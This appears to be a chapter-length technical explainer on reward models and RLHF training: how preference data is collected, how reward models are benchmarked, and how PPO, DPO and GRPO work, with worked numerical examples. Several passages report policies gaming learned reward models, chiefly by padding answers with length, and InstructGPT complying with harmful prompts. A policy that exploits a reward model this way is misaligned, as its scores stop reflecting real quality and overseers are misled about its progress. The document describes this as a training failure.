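Collecting human comparisons is slow and expensive, and developers increasingly use language models to compare answers instead. Anthropic did this for harmlessness in 2022 with its Constitutional AI method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes how the company trained a reward model for helpfulness on comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order because language models tend to favour an answer based on its position. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, and balanced the dataset so that chosen and rejected answers were of similar length overall. This left 66,000 pairs, all for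 prompts that didn't call for reasoning. The reward model trained on these pairs had R1's architecture with an added scalar output.

The filter removes a lot of noise, but it also removes the close calls, where people are most likely to disagree. The reward model then has to extrapolate to those cases from the clear ones. It now learns V3's preferences, which depend on V3's training data and the wording of the judging prompt.

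For safety, DeepSeek trained a second reward model to classify single answers instead of comparing pairs. The training data was 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines. This method suits a question with a fixed standard, because comparing two dangerous answers would still produce a winner. The safety model scored the whole completion, including the reasoning before the answer, whereas the helpfulness model scored only the final summary.

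Some preference pairs don't require a judge. For a mathematics problem, a correct solution can serve as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. For instruction following, Lambert describes sampling one answer to "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase" and another to "Describe the ocean" alone, then preferring the answer that follows the lowercase instruction.

### Length as a shortcut

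DeepSeek matched the lengths because a reward model learns any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. If the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, a model can get 60 per cent right by counting tokens, and extra length earns a higher score even when it adds nothing. Some of this preference may be legitimate, since longer answers often contain more information. But adding length is an easier way for the policy to raise its score than improving the answer.

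*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) shows this happening in training. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mostly by writing longer answers, which also accounted for much of its apparent progress on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. Answers stayed about the same length when the reward model had 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model also gave the best ArenaHard results after a correction for style. Presumably a larger network can recognise more of what makes an answer good, so it relies less on length.

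### Scoring the answer or the steps

For problems with a right answer, a reward model can estimate correctness instead of preference. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer, and a *process reward model* predicts whether each step is right. Apart from averaging, both use the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

In an outcome reward model as Lambert defines it, *i* runs over the tokens of the solution, *p*_i is the predicted probability of success at that token, and every *y*_i is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. In a process reward model, *i* runs over the steps, and *y*_i is 1 if that step is correct. Many researchers use "outcome reward model" more loosely, for any model that scores a whole answer.

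Suppose a solution to the train question reads: "From 14:20 to 17:00 is 2 h 45 min. The last five minutes don't count. So the journey takes 2 h 45 min." The first two steps are wrong, but the errors cancel out. An outcome model would learn from this solution that every token in it leads to success, while a process model would learn to score the first two steps low. The main arguments for process models are that they can penalize wrong steps even when the final answer is right, and that they show where a long solution went wrong. The drawback is that somebody has to label every step, and even the trained annotators of PRM800K made many mistakes.

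DeepSeek used neither kind for R1's reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the policy finds completions that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model also takes more compute and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek instead rewarded reasoning using answer checks and code tests, and used learned reward models only for general requests. It added the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more training on them could lead to hacking.

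### Judges that write their verdicts

The reward models described so far return a number directly. A *generative* reward model is a language model that writes its assessment as text, often with reasons, and ends with a verdict or a grade. Developers can prompt a general model to do this or fine-tune one for it. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests prompted and fine-tuned generative models alongside scalar models on legal questions. It shows the generative models each pair of answers in both orders to cancel position bias.

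A generative judge can work through a calculation before it decides, and developers can change its criteria by editing the prompt. But it writes many tokens where a scalar model needs one pass through the answer, so it is slower, which matters when training requires millions of scores. Developers appear to accept the slower scoring, as Lambert reports that current reinforcement learning relies heavily on language-model graders wherever a program can't check the result, often with a rubric of explicit criteria.

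### How researchers test reward models

The first widely used test, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts with one better and one worse answer, and measures how often the reward model scores the better one higher. The quality of such a test depends on its pairs. RM-Bench, which *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses alongside it, sets style against substance by pairing a strong answer containing a planted error with a weaker but more polished answer.

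*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by offering one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. About 70 per cent of the 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that hadn't appeared in earlier benchmarks. Models scored around 20 points lower than on the first version. The results below, for models available in mid-2025, are percentages. "Focus" means distinguishing a good answer from ones that stray from the question.

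| Reward model | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | Language-model judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |

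A small scalar model did best overall, although Gemini, a general model that can calculate, did much better in mathematics. Precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", were hard for all three.

The average includes a sixth category for questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and both well above "brown", so this category tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) checks whether the probabilities derived from the scores are calibrated, so that answers given a 73 per cent chance of being best are best 73 per cent of the time. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the rankings by calibration and by accuracy differ enough that one can't replace the other.

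### Do the tests predict training results?

Developers want a reward model that produces a good policy, and accuracy on a benchmark is only indirect evidence of that. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". It predicts performance well in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and performance on ordinary benchmarks. This is unsurprising because RewardBench 2 tests nearly the same task, picking the best of four answers.

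Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models on the same starting policy, and a higher-scoring reward model did not always produce a better policy. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but every reward model from the same lineage that scored between about 50 and 68 gave similarly good ones. Reward models built on a different relative of the policy's base model gave much worse policies, even when some of those reward models had top scores. Policies were also worse when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used for PPO.

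Other studies find weak or no links. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the best reward models of its time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow an individual user's preferences, obtained a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results. This is higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 of two older personalised tests, but still low. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and found correlations below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Their main experiments used another reward model in place of the true reward, but a language-model judge gave similar results.

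Shang and colleagues also offer the explanation that some errors do no harm. Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but a mistake about an answer the policy almost never writes has almost no effect on training. A mistake in ordering two answers that both score below the policy's average usually has almost no effect either, because training pushes the policy away from both.

Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the policy often answers the train question with "nearly 3 hours" and very rarely with "2 h 45 min". An accurate reward model gives the vague answer a middling score, above the policy's average. The vague answer then gains probability faster than the exact one because the policy writes it more often, and the policy can get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored "nearly 3 hours" as low as the incorrect "2 h 85 min" would do worse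 on a benchmark but could get the policy to the exact answer sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long, though only for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. When they stopped counting errors in which every rejected answer scored below the policy's average, accuracy usually predicted training results better, but the correlation still didn't exceed 0.4.

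When a judge writes out its reasons, their soundness may predict results after RLHF better than the accuracy of its verdicts does. In *R-Align* (2026), judges' accuracy on the HelpSteer3 dataset had a correlation of 0.37 with those results, while a score that also counted the soundness of their reasons had a correlation of 0.95. All the judges were between 73 and 76 per cent accurate, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation likely. Still, the 0.95 correlation suggests that a judge that reaches correct verdicts for bad reasons trains a policy poorly, perhaps because those reasons fail once the policy starts to write new kinds of answers.

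Choosing a reward model from a leaderboard is therefore risky. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

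## How does RLHF train against the reward model?

Once developers have a reward model, they can train the policy on prompts alone. For the last stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts with no demonstrations or rankings attached. The policy writes a completion, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser raises or lowers the probabilities of the completion's tokens. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

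$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the set 𝒟, *y* is a completion that the policy writes, and *r* is the reward model's score. The coefficient β sets how much the objective subtracts for each unit of KL divergence from the reference model, which is usually the SFT model. Most of the completions that OpenAI's contractors ranked came from SFT models, so the reward model's scores are less reliable for text that an SFT model would rarely write, and the penalty discourages the policy from writing such text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the penalty also keeps the policy's completions varied. Without it, the policy could give a single high-scoring answer every time.

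### One step of PPO

InstructGPT used PPO as its optimiser. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. In a language model, each token counts as one action. Suppose the policy answers the train question with "2 h 45 min" and an end-of-turn token, and the reward model scores the whole completion 1.2.

The program then applies the KL penalty. The reference model computes probabilities for the same tokens, and the program subtracts from each token's reward β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. Suppose the two models agree on every token except "45", to which the policy gave a probability of 0.6 and the reference model 0.3. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for "45" is 0.07. The program adds the score of 1.2 only at the last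 token.

PPO then has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. For this it uses a *value model*, a network that reads the prompt and the completion so far and predicts the total reward still to come. Before "45", the value model might predict 0.4, because the policy sometimes writes "2 h 85 min". After "45" it might predict 1.1. The difference between what happened at a token and what the value model had predicted is

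$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where *r*_t is the reward at token *t* after the penalty, *V*(*s*_t) is the prediction before the token and *V*(*s*_{t+1}) the prediction after it. *Generalized advantage estimation* adds up these differences from each token onwards and gives later ones less weight:

$$\hat{A}_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The full version also discounts later rewards, but OpenAI applied no discount for InstructGPT. The number λ is between 0 and 1, and the table shows its effect on the example.

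| Token | Reward after penalty | Prediction before | Prediction after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| h | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 45 | −0.07 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| min | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| End of turn | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With λ at 1, every token up to "45" gets the same credit, which is the reward received minus the value model's prediction. With λ at 0, nearly all the credit goes to "45", where the answer was decided. This allocation is better only if the value model's predictions are accurate, so training updates the value model alongside the policy, reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

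Ouyang and colleagues did this in batches of 512 completions, splitting each batch into eight minibatches and making one update per minibatch. The full run used 256,000 completions, about eight per prompt, so it took 500 rounds of sampling and 4,000 updates.

### Four networks in memory

PPO needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, and Wang and colleagues note that all four must be in memory at the same time. The memory each model needs depends mainly on whether it is being trained, because training requires storing a gradient for each parameter and the optimiser's state in addition to the parameters themselves.

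OpenAI stored InstructGPT's parameters as 16-bit numbers with 32-bit master copies, and trained with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages per parameter. If each average takes 32 bits and each gradient takes 16, a parameter in training takes 16 bytes of memory, compared with 2 for a frozen one. The rough figures below apply these sizes to the largest InstructGPT and leave out the intermediate results that the networks also have to store.

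| Network | Job | In training? | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the completions | Yes | 175 billion | 2,800 GB |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | No | 175 billion | 350 GB |
| Reward model | Scores each completion | No | 6 billion | 12 GB |
| Value model | Predicts the reward to come | Yes | 6 billion | 96 GB |

A value model as large as the policy would have raised the total from about 3,300 GB to about 6,000 GB. Ouyang and colleagues started the value model from the reward model, so using a small reward model made the value model small too. In their preliminary experiments, policies trained with 6-billion-parameter reward models were as strong as those trained with larger reward models.

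Later developers have most wanted to drop the value model. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, many early projects copied PPO because ChatGPT was known to use a variant of it, but several groups then got good results from simpler algorithms without a value model. GRPO also works without one, and compares each completion with others for the same prompt.

### The clipped objective

The first of the eight updates changes the policy, so the remaining completions in the batch come from a slightly outdated version of it. PPO corrects for this and limits how much the policy can gain from any one batch. It maximises

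$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the policy's current parameters, and θ_old for its parameters when it wrote the batch.
- ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of writing.
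- Â_t is the token's advantage.
- ε sets the width of the permitted range. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.2.
- The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and a ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε.
- 𝔼_t is the average over the tokens in the batch.

In the example, "45" had a probability of 0.6 and a positive advantage, so the updates make it more likely. When its probability reaches 0.72, the ratio is 1.2 and the clipped term stops growing, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If "85" in another completion had a probability of 0.3 and a negative advantage, it would stop contributing once its probability fell to 0.24.

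The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose updates on other completions have pushed the probability of "45" down to 0.42, a ratio of 0.7. The unclipped term is then smaller, so the gradient stays active and can push the probability back up. Updates on other tokens can also push a ratio outside the clip range, so the clip is not a hard limit, but pushing the ratio further does not increase that token's PPO objective. At the first update, every ratio is 1, so the gradient coefficient is the advantage.

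*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a computationally light approximation to a trust region, a limit on how far an update may move the policy. PPO's predecessor, TRPO, needed more computation to enforce such a limit. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, compared with −0.39 without the clip. The unclipped average was negative because that version did far worse than random on one task. Penalising the KL divergence between successive policies instead gave 0.74 at best.

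These were tiny networks that controlled robots. PPO as Schulman and colleagues describe it makes several passes over each batch, but InstructGPT's training made only one. The policy therefore had less time to drift from the version that generated the batch, and the clip probably took effect less often.

Clipping also doesn't replace the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The old policy in the ratio is replaced after every round of sampling, so a token whose probability rose by 20 per cent in each of ten rounds would end up about six times as likely. The penalty measures the total drift because the reference model stays the same throughout.

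### What reinforcement learning did for InstructGPT

In the InstructGPT project's best-known result, OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the smaller model was still less capable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 56 per cent with worked examples in the prompt, while GPT-3 scored 79 per cent.

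Comparing InstructGPT with an SFT model of the same size is a better test of what the reinforcement learning stage added. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model about 73 per cent of the time. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't merely learned its own labellers' preferences.

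InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

Most of the gain on TruthfulQA seems to have come from reinforcement learning. An automatic grader rated 25 per cent of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, 27 per cent of the SFT model's and 69 per cent of InstructGPT's. The gain was much smaller when the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, with figures of 24, 21 and 32 per cent. With that prompt, InstructGPT tended to avoid false statements by giving uninformative answers.

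The results on toxicity were more mixed. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, it was no less toxic. When the prompt asked for a biased and offensive continuation, InstructGPT was more toxic, with an average score of 0.40 from an automatic classifier, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement. Ouyang and colleagues had told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, and the model became better at doing what a prompt asked, even when the request was harmful, such as one for shoplifting tips.

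### The alignment tax

The policy improved on customers' prompts but got worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an *alignment tax*, and they worried that it would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

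| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

SFT already lowered scores on three of the four tests, but the largest losses appeared after PPO. To reverse them, the researchers mixed pretraining into the reinforcement learning. For every completion the policy wrote, they also trained it on eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining data, adding the two gradients together. This roughly doubled the training time and hardly affected the contractors' preferences. OpenAI calls this version InstructGPT. The scores did not fully recover, especially when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, the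 SQuADv2 score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 with PPO and recovered only to 59.9 with the mix.

A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler, but it didn't work. Ouyang and colleagues took the 1.3-billion-parameter model, made GPT-3 the reference model and raised β to 100 times its usual value. The declines in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason the declines remained is that the KL penalty only covers completions the policy writes for customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly penalise forgetting how to handle other text, as the pretraining loss does.

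### The best policy under a KL penalty

PPO approaches its goal in thousands of small steps, but mathematically the goal has an exact solution. For any reward *r*, the policy that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each completion's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by *Z*(*x*), which sums the results over all completions *y*′, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof that Rafailov and colleagues give takes one rearrangement. For a given prompt, the objective equals

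$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer with probability 0.1 and a poor one with probability 0.9, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 0.5, the good answer's factor is *e*² = 7.39 and the poor answer's is 1, so the good answer's probability becomes 0.739/(0.739 + 0.9), or 45 per cent. With β at 0.1, the good answer's factor is *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, and its probability rises to 99.96 per cent.

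At β = 0.5, the best policy still gives the poor answer more than half the time, because beyond that point the KL penalty grows faster than the reward. A policy that always gave the good answer would earn a reward of 1, but its KL divergence would be ln 10 = 2.30, so its total would be 1 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −0.15. The reference model scores 0.10. A policy that gives the good answer 45 per cent of the time scores 0.25, the highest possible total.

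The formula also shows that if the reference model gives a completion a probability of 0, the KL penalty keeps it at 0, whatever its reward. A completion with a tiny probability under the reference model becomes common only if its reward is large or β is small.

InstructGPT set the KL coefficient β to 0.02. At that value, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds under the optimal policy by *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, relative to the reference model. The optimal policy would therefore give the majority's choice practically every time, even though a one-point lead under the Bradley–Terry model means only that about 73 per cent of labellers prefer that answer. InstructGPT presumably never came close to this after 4,000 small updates, so the length of the run probably also limited how far the policy moved. OpenAI chose β empirically. Human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02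 and poor at both 0 and 2.

### DPO: the same goal without a reward model

Nobody can sample from the optimal policy directly, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible completion. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the formula anyway. They took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Every policy is thus the optimum for some reward, which one can read off from how far the policy has moved away from the reference model. The pairwise loss for reward models depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome term β log *Z*(*x*) cancels out. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

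$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

As before, *y*_c is the chosen completion, *y*_r the rejected one and σ the logistic function. The loss trains the policy as if it were a reward model whose score for a completion is β times the log ratio. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any preferences a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent can also be represented by a policy, provided the reference model gives every completion a probability above 0.

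A DPO update raises the chosen completion's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the update is proportional to the probability that the implicit reward model assigns to the wrong order, with the rejected completion ranked higher. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and this probability is 0.5. It shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Without this weighting, training could make the model's output degenerate.

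DPO needs less memory than PPO because it uses only the policy and the reference model. If all of PPO's four networks were the same size, they would take 36 bytes per parameter by the earlier calculation, compared with 18 for DPO. DPO also generates no text during training and has no value model to tune.

In 2023, DPO's results looked as good as PPO's or better. When the task was to complete film reviews positively, DPO earned a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. This suggests that PPO was not fully optimising its objective. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. People comparing the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time.

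The models had at most 6 billion parameters, though, and the comparison on dialogue was weak. Rafailov and colleagues' only PPO model for dialogue came from a public source, and they couldn't get it to beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their DPO model. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well.

### Stored pairs and fresh samples

DPO is an offline method because it learns from a fixed set of pairs. Its loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities in a pair, which can improve even when both probabilities fall. Suppose training lowers the probability of the right answer, "2 h 45 min", from 0.10 to 0.05 and that of the wrong answer, "2 h 85 min", from 0.20 to 0.02. The loss falls because the ratio of right to wrong has risen from 0.5 to 2.5, but the right answer is now half as likely. The lost 23 percentage points have gone to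 completions outside the pair, and the loss does not depend on which ones. In PPO, the policy would soon generate some of these completions, and the reward model would score them.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports this kind of failure. The researchers trained models with DPO and GRPO at several values of β and measured how often the output had the required format. DPO broke down at low β, while GRPO produced the right format every time, even with no KL penalty. The task is narrow, and the comparison favours GRPO because its reward explicitly deducted a point for a formatting error, while DPO learned only from stored preference pairs. The experiment still illustrates how much an offline method relies on the KL term to stop the rest of the distribution from degrading.

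DPO also has advantages. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that its updates are less noisy than those of PPO or GRPO, which estimate the reward from single samples, and that it can learn from completions another model wrote. But a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. Lambert considers methods such as DPO simpler, but thinks reinforcement learning has benefits that are hard to measure.

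*Iterative DPO* lies between the two. The policy periodically writes new completions, a preference model picks the better ones, and DPO continues on the new pairs. This generally works better than offline DPO. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) used controlled experiments to identify the explicit preference model as a key factor in the improvement, although the obvious explanation is that the new pairs reflect what the policy currently writes.

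Zhang then built an offline method, DP3O, that first trains a preference model and then trains the policy to match its probabilities. It performed about as well as iterative DPO with about 42 per cent less training time. If this result generalises, part of DPO's disadvantage comes from lacking a separate preference model, and developers could fix that part without sampling from the policy during training. Fresh samples probably still help, as they did when Shao and colleagues tested online rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

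## How does GRPO work?

GRPO is PPO without the value model. PPO uses that model to predict the expected reward at each token, while GRPO estimates the expected reward by averaging the rewards of several completions of the same prompt. Like PPO, GRPO trains on fresh completions and clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, and its reward can come from human preferences.

Shao and colleagues dropped the value model for two reasons. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the finished completion, while the value model has to predict well at every token. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a 15-billion-parameter model on tasks with checkable answers, names the same two problems.

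By the earlier estimate, PPO's four networks would need 36 bytes of memory per parameter if they were all the same size. Removing the value model reduces this to 20. If a program computes the reward and there is no KL penalty, only the policy is left in memory, and it needs 16.

### One step of GRPO

A GRPO step runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of prompts and records the current policy as π_old.
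2. The policy writes a group of *G* completions, *o*₁ to *o*_G, for each prompt *q*.
3. A reward model or a checking program gives each completion a reward, *r*₁ to *r*_G.
4. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the completion's advantage.
5. The optimiser updates the policy one or more times on these completions, and the next step starts with new ones.

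The advantage of every token in completion *i* is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the optimiser maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\Big],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)$$

$$C_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)$$

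Here *J*_i is the contribution of completion *i*, and *C* is PPO's clipped term, with the same ratio ρ. The factor 1/|*o*_i| averages over the tokens of a completion. *D* estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at each token:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1$$

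GRPO subtracts the KL penalty from the objective, rather than from the rewards as InstructGPT's PPO did, so the advantages depend only on the completions' scores. Suppose the policy gives "45" a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3. *D* is then 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. At the first update, the penalty changes the token's gradient coefficient by β(0.5 − 1), which is −0.02 if β is 0.04. If the policy's probability were 0.15, the change would be +0.04, which would push the probability up towards the reference model's 0.3.

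Standardising the rewards also removes any constant that the reward model adds to all the scores for one prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine this constant.

### Eight answers to the train question

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the train question, and a program gives a reward of 1 to "2 h 45 min" and 0 to anything else. If two answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25. The population standard deviation, which divides by eight, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

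| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A success gets a large positive advantage on a prompt that the policy usually fails, and a failure gets a large negative one on a prompt that it usually solves. A mistake in the reward can therefore push the policy strongly in the wrong direction. For example, if seven answers read "2 h 45 min" and the eighth reads "165 minutes", a program that accepts only the first wording gives the eighth answer a negative advantage, the largest in magnitude in the group, even though it is correct.

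When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes only its KL term. This happens often. A policy that solves a prompt 90 per cent of the time will get all eight answers right in 43 per cent of groups. One that solves it 1 per cent of the time will get all eight wrong in 92 per cent of groups. Even with 64 answers per group, it will get all of them wrong in 53 per cent of groups. Training therefore depends on prompts that the policy can solve sometimes but not always, and the set of such prompts changes as the policy improves.

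Larger groups also give a steadier average. If the policy's true success rate is 50 per cent, the mean of eight rewards is typically off by about 0.18, and the mean of 64 by about 0.06.

### Every token gets the same credit

In the group with two right answers, one of the wrong ones might read: "From 14:20 to 17:00 is 2 h 40 min, and 5 more minutes make 2 h 50 min." The first step is correct, but its tokens get the same advantage of −0.58 as the rest of the answer. The correct step can still be reinforced overall. Ignoring the division by length, if it appears in both right answers and in three of the six wrong ones, its advantages add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73. If it appears in all eight, they add up to zero. GRPO thus identifies which steps matter by comparing completions, and it needs many of them.

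Shao and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that uses a process reward model to score each step of an answer. The algorithm standardises all the step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and all later ones. In their experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version did better than the one that scored whole answers. But it needs a reward model that can judge steps, and later developers of reasoning models have mostly scored only the result.

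### The DeepSeekMath run

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train their instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The policy generated 64 completions per question, each up to 1,024 tokens, and a learned reward model scored them. The KL coefficient β was 0.04.

The policy was updated only once after each round of sampling, so the ratio was always 1 and the clip never took effect. In effect, the run made completions more likely if they scored above their group's average and less likely if they scored below it.

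| Test | Instruction-tuned model (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.2 |
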